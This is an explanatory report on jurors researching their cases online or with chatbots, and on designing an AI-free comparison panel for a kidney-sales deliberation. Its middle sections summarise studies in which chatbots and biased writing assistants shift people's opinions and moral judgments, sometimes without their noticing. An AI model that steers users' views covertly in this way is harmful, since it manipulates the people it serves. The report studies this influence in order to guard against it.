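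Paul Richards, a juror in Cardiff, was also caught by chance. About a week into a murder trial, an usher overheard him telling other jurors about joint enterprise, the law under which people who help or encourage a crime can be guilty of it. Richards admitted he had found a Guardian article on the subject. The judge discharged the jury, and a new one convicted one of the defendants of murder. In October 2025 another judge, Tracey Lloyd-Clarke, sent Richards to prison for four months. She said that without the usher the breach might never have been discovered, and that the jury could have based its verdicts on a misunderstanding of the law, according to the Press Association's *Jail for Cardiff juror who did his own research into murder trial* (2025).

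A similar breach in Los Angeles did less damage. On 16 June 2026, the same day Bucci dealt with the ChatGPT search in Georgia, Judge Huey Cotton declared a mistrial in a civil case against the singer Chris Brown, whose dog had mauled his housekeeper. A juror had searched the internet and shared the results with the others. Curcio (2026), in *Judge Declares Mistrial in Chris Brown Dog-Mauling Trial After Juror Misconduct*, does not report how Cotton found out. Brown was about to testify as the first witness, and another pool of prospective jurors was already waiting, so Cotton expected to restart the trial two days later.

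Jurors sometimes stop a breach themselves. In a Georgia child molestation case, a juror offered to show the others a screenshot on her phone, but the foreperson told her they couldn't consider it. She put the phone away, and the jury never discussed what was on it. An appeals court upheld the convictions, according to *Despite alleged juror misconduct court affirms molestation convictions*, by the law firm Bernard Brody.

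However, courts cannot count on jurors to report one another. *Almost a quarter of jurors confused about rules on internet use* (University College London, 2013) describes a survey in which English jurors were less likely to report a fellow juror for misusing the internet or social media than for bullying or possible jury tampering, because they felt uncomfortable doing so. The known cases are therefore a poor guide to how often jurors do research, since they mostly involve jurors who talked about what they had found or brought it into court.

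### How many jurors look things up

Cheryl Thomas, who directs the jury project at University College London, has come closest to measuring the problem. English law keeps jurors' deliberations secret but lets researchers ask jurors about other things. Thomas surveys real jurors at court after they reach a verdict, so her results do not depend on students or volunteers imagining what they would do.

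Her 2010 report included a survey of 668 jurors in 62 cases, according to REF's *Influencing law, policy and practice in jury trials*, a summary written for Britain's assessment of university research. In the survey, 5% of jurors in ordinary cases and 12% in high-profile cases admitted looking online for information about their trial. Larger shares, 13% and 26% respectively, had seen such information without necessarily looking for it. Hearsay, a journal for barristers in Queensland, Australia, reports these figures and notes that most of the jurors who went online were over 30.

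Even if each juror has only a 5% chance of looking up the case, independently of the others, about 46% of twelve-person juries will include at least one who does. The chance that none does is 0.95¹², or about 54%. The table gives the same calculation for other figures from Thomas's surveys.

| What jurors admitted | Share of jurors | Twelve-person juries with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Viewing the crime scene online or looking up the parties, 2012–13 | 1% | 11% |
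| Looking for information about an ordinary case, 2010 | 5% | 46% |
| Looking for information about a high-profile case, 2010 | 12% | 78% |

The first row comes from a later survey of 239 jurors in 20 London cases, described in Solicitors Journal's *16 per cent of jurors believe they cannot use internet at all*. Its lower figure covers only particular kinds of search, so it does not mean that jurors had become more obedient.

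Jurors on the same case are not fully independent. They hear the same confusing testimony, and one may encourage another to look something up. In *R v K*, an Australian murder case that Hearsay describes, several jurors researched the defendant and discovered that he had also been accused of murdering his second wife. If jurors who do research tend to serve together, they affect fewer juries than if they were spread randomly. If 5% of jurors did research, and either everyone on a jury did it or nobody did, only 5% of juries would be affected.

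On the other hand, the 5% is probably an underestimate, because it includes only people willing to admit they disobeyed a judge. The true share of affected juries in ordinary cases could therefore be higher or lower than 46%, but it is likely to be far higher than the share that English judges discharge for outside research.

These surveys also long predate chatbots. Jurors who ask ChatGPT about everything from recipes to tax may find it harder to stop during a trial than jurors in 2010 found it to stop using search engines. No comparable survey has measured how many jurors ask a chatbot about their case.

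### Do clearer rules help?

Some jurors break the rules because they misunderstand them. In Thomas's 2012–13 survey, 73% of jurors understood the rules on internet use. Another 16% thought they could not use the internet for anything during the trial, 5% thought there were no restrictions, and 2% believed they could research the case if they didn't let it affect their judgment.

In 2015 England created specific offences for jurors who research their case or share what they find, with a maximum of two years in prison. Thomas's team later surveyed 201 jurors on 17 juries and found that 92% knew not to discuss the case on social media, but 51% mistakenly thought they could look up legal terms and 15% mistakenly thought they could look up the defendant.

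Her team concluded that courts were giving jurors too much information on their first morning. The team helped produce a new notice that summarised the rules, urged jurors to make sure they understood them and explained how to ask questions. The notice included a picture of a prison, with an arrow pointing to the entrance. When the team tested it in 2017 on 404 jurors from 34 other juries, almost all of them understood the most important rules. An improvement that large is hard to attribute to chance, although the before-and-after comparison was not a randomised experiment.

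Jurors who understand a rule may still break it. In 2021, when the new notice was already in use, a solicitor with more than 25 years' experience was serving on a jury in England. The judge had told the jurors not to speculate about the size of a room where an offence had allegedly taken place 40 years earlier. The solicitor looked at a property website on her iPad, and the court clerk saw her and overheard her telling other jurors what she had found. Hearsay reports that the complainant had to give evidence again, and that the solicitor received a two-month prison sentence and an eight-year suspension from practice.

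Punishment can deter only jurors who know about it. In the 2012–13 survey, 62% of respondents had not heard of the English jurors sent to prison, even though the courthouses had posted news clippings about them. Penalties also vary widely. When the Lehrmann trial collapsed, the Australian Capital Territory could not punish jurors for outside research, according to LSJ. A New Jersey court fined a juror $11,227 in 2021, which Hearsay describes as one of the most severe American penalties for this kind of misconduct.

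Many of these jurors seem to have been trying to do the job well. Jeremy Gans, a law professor, told SBS's *Who killed you?* that jurors who do their own research often have good intentions. Richards's lawyer said Richards had struggled to understand joint enterprise and had taken his oath very seriously. Dallas claimed she had looked up "grievous" because she didn't want to look foolish by asking the judge. The High Court had good reason to doubt the rest of her story, but other jurors may well share that fear. Making it easier for jurors to ask questions might prevent some research that the threat of prison does not.

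### Instructions that mention AI

In March 2025 a committee proposed adding AI to New Mexico's standard instruction for civil juries. The proposed wording, published in the New Mexico Supreme Court's *Proposed Revisions to the Uniform Jury Instructions* (2025), extended an existing ban on search engines and social media to "artificial intelligence (AI) such as ChatGPT". The court invited public comments for a month and received none. The instruction now includes the reference to ChatGPT.

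The Ninth Circuit revised its *1.15 Conduct of the Jury* the same month. The instruction lists seven social media platforms by name but does not mention AI. Neither does the court's *3.2 Consideration of Evidence*, the reminder that judges give at the end of a trial, which dates from 2020, before ChatGPT existed.

Both Ninth Circuit texts ban any research, so they still forbid a juror to ask a chatbot about the case. But a juror might not think of every use of a chatbot as research. If she pastes in her notes on the testimony and asks for a summary, she has not looked anything up and may believe she is only getting organised. That excuse is harder to believe if the instruction explicitly forbids AI.

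When a ban lists particular tools, jurors may take the list as complete. At the start of the trial, the judge reminded Dallas and her fellow jurors of a case in which a juror got into trouble over Facebook. Dallas later told the police she remembered a ban on posting to Facebook and Twitter but not one on using the internet. The High Court decided that she was lying, but Thomas's later survey suggests that other people could make the same mistake honestly. Almost all respondents knew the rule about social media, but half did not know they were forbidden to look up legal terms. A law can have similar gaps. Queensland's Jury Act forbids jurors to inquire about the defendant. This does not cover asking a chatbot what manslaughter means, though a judge could forbid that separately.

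The safest wording is probably a general ban on outside help, followed by a few examples that include chatbots. The National Law Review advises defence lawyers to request an instruction that prohibits generative AI by name, and to ask prospective jurors about their use of it at voir dire. This is sensible, but nobody has shown that mentioning ChatGPT makes jurors less likely to use it. The nearest evidence is Thomas's 2017 results, which measured what jurors understood rather than what they did.

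The evidence on giving jurors reasons for the ban is also indirect. Experiments on inadmissible evidence suggest that jurors comply more often when a judge explains a ruling. Courts usually give jurors two reasons: outside information may be inaccurate, and using it is unfair to the parties. The first will persuade fewer people as chatbots improve, because a juror whose chatbot is usually right may think that consulting it will help her reach the correct verdict. Dallas made a similar argument when she said that the newspaper article was public and the object of a trial was to find the truth. Fairness is a better reason to give such a juror because it does not depend on the chatbot being wrong.

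### What changes when a juror asks a chatbot

Search engines traditionally gave jurors a list of pages to choose from, and jurors could see who had written each one. A lawyer writing in the National Law Review argues that someone who reads a Wikipedia article probably recognises it as informal, but a chatbot's confident answer, with citations, sounds like legal authority. A juror who asks about negligence might get a definition that is wrong for her state, or an invented case, and have no way of noticing. The argument is plausible, but it does not come from a study of jurors.

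Hearsay describes an exchange in which ChatGPT wrongly called section 23 of Queensland's Criminal Code a defence of provocation to murder. When told of the mistake, ChatGPT turned to the correct subject, accident, but still got the law badly wrong. Chatbots have improved greatly since then, so a juror today is less likely to get such a poor answer. But a more accurate chatbot may also be more persuasive, and a juror who trusts it has less reason to question its remaining mistakes.

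A chatbot can also apply the law to the case. The newspaper article Richards found explained joint enterprise only in general. If he had described the evidence to a chatbot, it could have given him an opinion on each defendant's guilt and answered his objections. That opinion would have depended on his description. A juror who already favours one side may leave out facts that help the other, then treat the chatbot's agreement as independent support.

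The distinction between searching and asking a chatbot is also disappearing, because search engines now put AI-written answers above their links. In October 2026 England's High Court found that a senior prosecutor had relied on a nonexistent court decision when she decided to continue prosecuting a child. Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child* (2026) reports that the Guardian understood the false case to have come from an AI response to an internet search. The judges ruled that the mistake had not affected the outcome. If a lawyer can be misled this way, a juror who searches for a legal term could be too, without deciding to use AI.

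AI can influence a jury even if every juror obeys the ban on outside research. *UK trial halts over witness' AI use* (So, 2026) reports that an English trial stopped in 2026 because the complainant had prepared for court with AI-generated documents. An instruction to jurors cannot prevent this influence, because it reaches them through testimony they are supposed to consider.

A judge who learns that a juror has used a chatbot then has to find out what it said. McCallum could read the paper from the Lehrmann trial and consider how it might have affected the jury, and the Guardian article that Richards read was available to anyone. The National Law Review warns that with a chatbot it is particularly hard to establish which one the juror used, what the juror asked and what it answered. Repeating the question may not help, because a chatbot can give a different answer each time.

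Chatbot conversations sometimes leave a detailed record. In June 2026 prosecutors used a man's ChatGPT logs as evidence when they tried him over the Pacific Palisades fire in Los Angeles. The jury could not agree on a verdict, according to TechSpot's *Prosecutors used a man's ChatGPT logs*, but the case shows that courts can obtain such conversations. A juror's log could reveal more than a search history because it would contain the chatbot's full answers and the juror's account of the evidence. But a judge would first need a reason to look for the log, and the juror might have deleted it.

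Phone records would often fail to show that a juror had consulted a chatbot. In September 2026 a Massachusetts judge declared a mistrial in the murder case against Lindsay Clancy, whose lawyers argued that she was not criminally responsible for killing her three children. Eleven jurors agreed, but one did not. Clancy's lawyer alleged that the holdout had used a phone during deliberations and asked for a record of his calls and texts. *Lindsay Clancy's attorney asks judge to investigate the lone juror* (Casey, 2026) reports no finding that the juror did anything wrong. Even if a court granted the request, a list of calls and texts would not reveal a conversation with a chatbot.

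American courts often presume that a juror's outside research was harmful, as Weinman did with the Sheppard jurors' unmonitored telephone calls. Prosecutors would struggle to rebut that presumption if a juror had used a chatbot and nobody could recover the conversation. But the presumption helps a defendant only if someone discovers the research. As of late June 2026, the National Law Review knew of no civil verdict overturned because a juror had used AI, but suspected that jurors had already used it undetected.

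## Applying the legal findings to a panel shielded from AI

Suppose an organiser recruits twelve people to spend ten days deciding whether it should be legal to pay living donors for a kidney. They read briefing papers, question experts, argue and vote, all without AI. A second panel considers the same question with a chatbot's help. The organiser wants any difference between the two decisions to come from the AI, so the first panel needs protection from information shaped by AI, much as a jury needs protection from news coverage of its case.

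Courts designed most of their safeguards for coverage of a single case. On a panel considering kidney sales, a few members may have asked a chatbot about the subject, but many more will have spent years reading AI-written answers about health, money and fairness. The closest legal parallel to that background influence is general publicity, meaning coverage of other cases, or of crime as a whole, that affects how jurors see their own case.

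### What general publicity does to jurors

Edith Greene and Elizabeth Loftus discovered the effect of general publicity by accident, in research published in 1984. As Locatelli recounts, they were studying how eyewitness testimony in a trial summary affects mock jurors when the conviction rate suddenly dropped. Many participants wrote afterwards that they had acquitted because of a man named Titus, who was then in the news. A court had convicted him of rape that March and overturned the conviction in June, after a Seattle Times investigation. The victim had identified the wrong man. Titus's case was unrelated to the one in the experiment.

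Greene and Loftus then asked people from the community whether they had heard of another case with a mistaken eyewitness, and had them judge the trial from the first study. Those who had heard of such a case were less likely to convict. The researchers did not control who saw the news in either study, and people who remember a story about a wrongful conviction may already have distrusted eyewitnesses. But the Titus case probably caused the sudden drop, given the first group's explanations.

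In the first study in *Effects of General Pretrial Publicity on Juror Decisions*, Kovera (2002) showed participants a news story about rape that favoured either the defence or the prosecution. Those who saw the story favouring the defence were more likely to say they would need more evidence before convicting a defendant. In the second study, participants watched several news stories, including either a rape story that favoured the prosecution or the defence, or a story unrelated to rape. Then, in what was presented as a separate study, they described their attitudes to rape, watched a rape trial and rated the trial and its witnesses. The rape stories changed how much importance participants gave to evidence about the complainant's behaviour, and the effect depended on their existing attitudes.

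These jurors had learned nothing about the defendant, so they would have had nothing to report at voir dire, but the news had changed how much proof they wanted and which evidence they thought mattered. A chatbot could have a similar effect on a panel member who has never asked it about kidney sales. If its answers to other medical questions usually treat personal choice as the starting point, she may come to assume that a ban on sales needs justifying, while another member assumes that allowing them does.

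Kovera expected these small changes to add up, because people watch many such stories over the years. She suggested that a continuance might work better than voir dire or instructions, since the stories would come to mind less easily as time passed. Her results cast some doubt on this, because how easily attitudes came to mind could not fully explain the effect on participants' judgments of the evidence. General coverage and chatbot use also continue while a trial is on hold.

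### How far AI moves opinions, and for how long

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. In the first experiment, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI or a human for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI moved opinions by 12.9 points, ordinary people by 4.7, and elite debaters by 8.3, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and the researchers had paid them to prepare.

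The researchers told the AI to persuade, so a chatbot answering an ordinary question may move opinion less. But the experiment measured only one conversation, and people use chatbots repeatedly.

Much of the shift in opinion from a chatbot conversation may fade. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained after a month.

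Changes in moral judgments may last longer. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate on a nine-point scale how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting an incompetent relative. A chatbot then argued for a stricter view of acts they had rated low and a more lenient view of acts they had rated high. Among the 26 people who had rated some acts low, the average for those acts rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 two weeks later. For the acts rated high, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and then to 6.8. Participants found this chatbot no more convincing than one that talked about something else, which Teng and colleagues take as a sign that they had not noticed its influence.

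This study is weaker than its title suggests. Extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle when people rate something a second time. The chatbot was pushing ratings in the same direction, so this drift could explain the change. The comparison conversations were about acts rated near the middle on average, where the drift would not show. Teng and colleagues say that further analyses ruled this explanation out, but the sample was small and the participants' average age was 23. The study is the most relevant experiment for a panel on a moral question, but it needs repeating with more people.

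AI can also influence people who never ask for its opinion. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 people wrote a post about whether social media is good for society. The researchers gave some of them a writing assistant set to favour one side. The assistant shifted both what these people wrote and the opinions they gave in a later survey.

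In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, published in March 2026, Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues confirmed with 2,582 people that when an AI assistant completed their sentences with a bias towards one side of an issue, their attitudes moved the same way. The issues included the death penalty and whether felons should vote, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Teng and colleagues note that attitudes shifted even when the researchers had explicitly warned people about the bias.

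Judges' instructions to disregard publicity often fail in a similar way, but that result conflicts with Fein's experiments, in which mock jurors ignored a source they had reason to suspect. This may be because Fein's jurors could reject a specific story, whereas a writer who accepts a suggested phrase has made the argument herself. She may defend it as her own even though she knows the assistant is biased.

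The AI figures aren't directly comparable with those from the jury research because they measure different things. The 16 points in the publicity meta-analyses are a difference in the share of jurors voting guilty. The 12.9 points are an average shift on an agreement scale, and the number of votes that would change depends on how many people started near the middle. Hackenburg and colleagues also took their main measurement as soon as the chat ended, while the 16 points are what remains after jurors have heard a trial. Publicity's effect on mock jurors was about half as large after the evidence as before it. Ten days of argument might weaken a chatbot's influence in the same way, but nobody has tested that.

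### How few people are unexposed

Half of Americans have now used a chatbot. If the organiser picks twelve Americans at random, the chance that none of them has used one is 0.5¹², or one in 4,096. In 2024, when the figure was 33%, the chance was about one in 122.

The odds depend heavily on what counts as exposure. In the table, the first and last percentages are assumptions for illustration.

| What counts as exposure | Share of people exposed | Chance that a random twelve includes nobody exposed | People to screen, on average, to find twelve unexposed |
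|---|---|---|---|
| Asking a chatbot about the panel's question | 10% | 28% | 13 |
| Ever using a chatbot | 50% | 0.02% | 24 |
| Ever reading or hearing anything AI-shaped | 99% | Practically none | 1,200 |

An organiser who can interview a few dozen people can therefore easily find twelve who have never used a chatbot, but they would make an unrepresentative panel. People who still avoid chatbots probably differ from everyone else in age, work and attitude to technology, and those differences could affect what they think about selling kidneys.

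Panelists who had never opened a chatbot would still not be free of AI's influence. Hundreds of millions of people, including people in politics, law and universities, draft text with AI, according to *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), and panelists read what those people write. They may also accept autocomplete suggestions in Gmail or Google Docs without thinking of that as using AI. Williams-Ceci mentioned these suggestions to PsyPost in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

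The organiser can realistically aim for a panel that has had no AI help with this question and gets none during its ten days of deliberation. "AI-free" can describe those ten days but not the members' whole past.

### What each safeguard could do

*Screening* can find people who have already discussed the question with a chatbot, but only if they remember and admit it. Asking only about kidneys would reveal the question and might send candidates home to look it up, so it is safer to include kidneys in a list of a dozen topics. Candidates could also agree to search their chat histories in front of an interviewer, which would give a better record than most jurors have of what they have read.

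Asking candidates whether they can be impartial would add little. *Pretrial Publicity, Voir Dire, and Challenges for Cause* (The Jury Expert, 2013) describes a 1975 study in which people who had seen hostile publicity but said they could be fair still convicted more often than people who had seen none. Screening also can't detect the background influence that Kovera studied, and removing everyone who might be affected by it would leave no one to serve on the panel.

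*Instructions* are much better suited to keeping members away from AI than to making them disregard what they have already learned from it. Members can follow a rule against using AI from now on, and the organiser can check that they understand it. To disregard what they have already learned, they would have to know which of their ideas came from AI. The ban needs to begin with the invitation and cover search engines that put AI answers above their links, as well as asking friends who might consult a chatbot for them.

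An organiser also has less authority than a judge. Courts can send jurors to prison for doing research, and some jurors do it anyway. A panel's organiser can withhold a fee or dismiss a member, so the ban depends more on members caring about the experiment. The organiser can help by explaining the reason for the rule, which is that even one consultation would spoil the comparison, however good the chatbot's answer was.

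*Delay* could mean asking members to give up AI for a month before the first session. Postponing the whole panel by a year, as a continuance postpones a trial, would give people another year of chatbots, and the share who have used them is rising. If a chatbot had moved someone's opinion by 10 points, the 2025 results suggest that about 4 would remain after a month. That estimate comes from political opinions after one conversation with an AI that was trying to persuade. Teng and colleagues found that shifts in moral judgments had not faded after two weeks, so a month may achieve less on this question. A month without AI would also be hard on people who use it in their jobs, and some would refuse to take part.

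*Moving elsewhere* helps a court when people in another town know less about the case, as most of the Bostonians in the Sean Bell study did, but the same few chatbots are available almost everywhere. The organiser could look for a region or country where people use them less. People there might also differ in religion, income or experience of health care, all of which can affect views on paying for kidneys, so the AI-assisted panel would have to come from the same place. Deliberative polls held before ChatGPT's release avoid the problem, but only for the questions they covered.

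*Isolation* does the most to stop members consulting AI during the ten days. In a residential centre without phones or internet access, a member who wonders how many donors suffer complications has to ask an expert or use the library. The library could hold books printed before 2022 and newer material that the organiser has checked.

But isolating a panel from chatbots doesn't undo their earlier effects. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* describes experiments in which people performed a simulated medical diagnosis task with biased AI recommendations and kept making the same errors after the recommendations stopped. Moral reasoning differs greatly from classifying images of tissue samples, but the experiments show why we can't assume that ten days without AI would return panelists to how they thought before they used it.

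Isolation itself might also change the decision, as the Simpson jury's history suggests. The AI-assisted panel should therefore live in the same kind of building as the shielded panel, for the same ten days and under the same rules about visitors and telephone calls.

Replacement members let a panel continue after a dismissal. The organiser could recruit sixteen people, have all of them read the papers and hear the experts, and keep four out of the discussions. If a member admits on the third day that she used a chatbot, one of the four can take her place. This works well if she has not yet shared what she learned from the chatbot. If she has already repeated its best argument, the other eleven will still have heard it after she is replaced.

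Courts start again only as a last resort, because a mistrial means recalling witnesses and making families wait. Starting again is easier for a panel because nobody is on trial, the experts' evidence can be filmed, and the organiser can run several panels at once and set aside any that AI has influenced. The rules for setting panels aside must be fixed before anyone sees the votes, or the organiser could end up discarding those with inconvenient results.

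Testing whether AI changes a panel's decision requires several panels of each kind. If unaided panels were equally likely to approve or reject kidney sales, two of them would disagree half the time. A difference between one AI-free panel and one AI-assisted panel would therefore be weak evidence that AI had an effect. Suppose AI raised the share of panels that approved from 35% to 65%, which would be a very large effect. By the usual statistical standards, the organiser would need about 40 panels of each kind to have a good chance of detecting it, or 960 people in panels of twelve. Comparing members' individual opinions before and after deliberation would require fewer people, but members of the same panel influence one another, so their opinions can't be treated as independent results.

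### Where the comparison with juries fails

Much AI influence is unlabeled, so a panel member can't refuse it as the New Zealand jurors refused to hear about television coverage, and she can't report exposure she doesn't know about. *Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of writing with AI, notes that opinionated assistants often change users' attitudes without their noticing. Courts rely heavily on the duty to report outside information, but here it would catch only the obvious cases.

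Juries mainly decide facts, and the judge tells them what standard of proof to apply. If a news story makes a juror demand more evidence than the law requires, she has departed from a known standard. A panel on kidney sales has to choose its own standards, such as how much weight to give a poor donor's consent. If a chatbot persuades a member to give that consent more weight, no rule makes that an error. The organiser can say only that her view differs from the one she would have held without AI, which is why the comparison panel matters and why it is so hard to assemble.

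A trial also has a closed body of evidence. Anything the judge has not admitted is outside information, so a court can identify a breach by its content. A panel member considering a moral question, by contrast, may properly draw on her religion, a novel or her brother's years on dialysis. The same argument, such as that a ban drives the trade underground, might come from a chatbot or from a conversation at work. The panel's rule therefore has to concern where an idea came from, which people remember less well than the idea itself.

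The most awkward difference is that AI may enter through the panel's own materials, as already happens in courts. The National Law Review describes a Mississippi case in which lawyers on both sides filed briefs full of AI errors. It also describes two federal judges whose decisions contained serious inaccuracies linked to apparent AI use by their offices, and a self-described AI expert who submitted an AI-generated statement with invented citations. The article advises lawyers to question every expert witness about the AI tools behind their reports.

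An organiser could do the same, and could require experts to write their papers without AI. Checking the citations would catch invented ones, but not an accurate summary that leaves out one side's best point. In the 2025 persuasion experiments, reading a 200-word message by GPT-4o must have moved opinions by about 7 points, since a conversation with the same model moved them 2.94 points, or 41%, more. Briefing papers are supposed to be balanced, and opposing slants can offset each other, but the organiser would have to know which way each paper leaned.

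Experts have past exposure to AI too, and no rule will supply the panel with experts who have learned nothing through it. A surgeon who speaks without notes may have formed her view of the research from AI summaries. The organiser can ask her how she reached that view and invite another expert to disagree, as in a deliberative poll.

### Does isolation remove useful knowledge?

Shielding people from AI may make them less informed. Hackenburg and colleagues found evidence that the AI's advantage over human debaters came from supplying more information more quickly. Its replies averaged 294 words, against 54 for the debaters. When the researchers limited the AI to human message length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. If people changed their minds because they had learned something relevant, an organiser would be wrong to treat the change as contamination.

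Greene and Loftus's jurors raise the same difficulty. They had learned from news of the Titus case that an honest victim can identify the wrong man, which is true and worth knowing in any trial that depends on an eyewitness. A lawyer could call their acquittals biased, because no witness had mentioned Titus, or say that the news had made them better jurors.

The AI-free panel exists for comparison, and nobody has to adopt its decision. It can be useful even if it is worse informed, just as patients on a placebo help to test a drug. But a very ignorant panel would be a poor comparison, because everyone would expect the better-informed one to differ. The organiser should therefore give both panels the same checked facts about waiting lists, surgical risks and what has happened where payment is legal. Any remaining difference would then owe less to basic information and more to the AI's choice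 of material, framing and arguments.

That answers part of the objection. It also removes some of the benefit of AI, whose main contribution may be finding facts that the briefing papers missed. A third set of panels could separate the effect of the AI's information from the effect of its persuasion. People would check the facts that the AI gave the assisted panels, write them up plainly and hand them to panels with no access to AI. If those panels moved towards the assisted panels' decisions, the information would be the likely cause. Otherwise, the organiser would have reason to look more closely at how the AI persuades. Nobody appears to have run a comparison like this with panels that deliberate for days.

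### Design choices the evidence favours

"Tested" in the table means researchers have collected data on the main claim behind a choice, usually from mock jurors or short online experiments. Nobody has tested any of these choices on a ten-day panel.

| Design choice | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Start the ban on AI with the invitation, and reveal the question only after isolation begins | Inferred | Isolation can't undo earlier exposure, as in Sheppard's trial |
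| Ask what candidates have asked chatbots, and give little weight to promises of impartiality | Tested for promises; inferred for chatbots | Mock jurors who said they could disregard publicity convicted about as often as those with doubts |
| Keep the rules short and check that members understand them | Tested for understanding, not for obedience | Surveys of English jurors before and after a new notice |
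| Name chatbots and AI search answers in the ban | Inferred | Jurors misread bans that list only some tools |
| Do not rely on warnings to undo AI's influence | Tested | Biased writing assistants changed the views of people who had been warned |
| Ask members to stop using AI for a month beforehand | Inferred | Political opinions lost more than half of an AI-induced shift in a month |
| House both kinds of panel in the same way | Inferred | Isolation may affect decisions by itself |
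| Have people write the briefing papers, and question experts about their use of AI | Inferred | Short AI-written messages move opinions |
| Give both kinds of panel the same checked facts | Inferred | Much of AI's persuasive advantage comes from information |
| Run many panels, and decide in advance when to exclude one | Inferred | Unaided panels will often disagree by chance |

Few organisers could afford all of this, and the hotel is probably the first thing to give up. In ordinary cases, 5% of English jurors admitted looking something up. If panel members did so in the evenings at the same rate, 88% of twelve-person panels would contain at most one member who had. That member might still persuade the others, and volunteers who face no penalty may break the rule more often than jurors do. But with only one or two panels of each kind, the organiser could not tell AI's influence from chance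 even if every member obeyed. The organiser would probably learn more from thirty panels that sleep at home than from three in a hotel, as long as the assisted panels sleep at home too.
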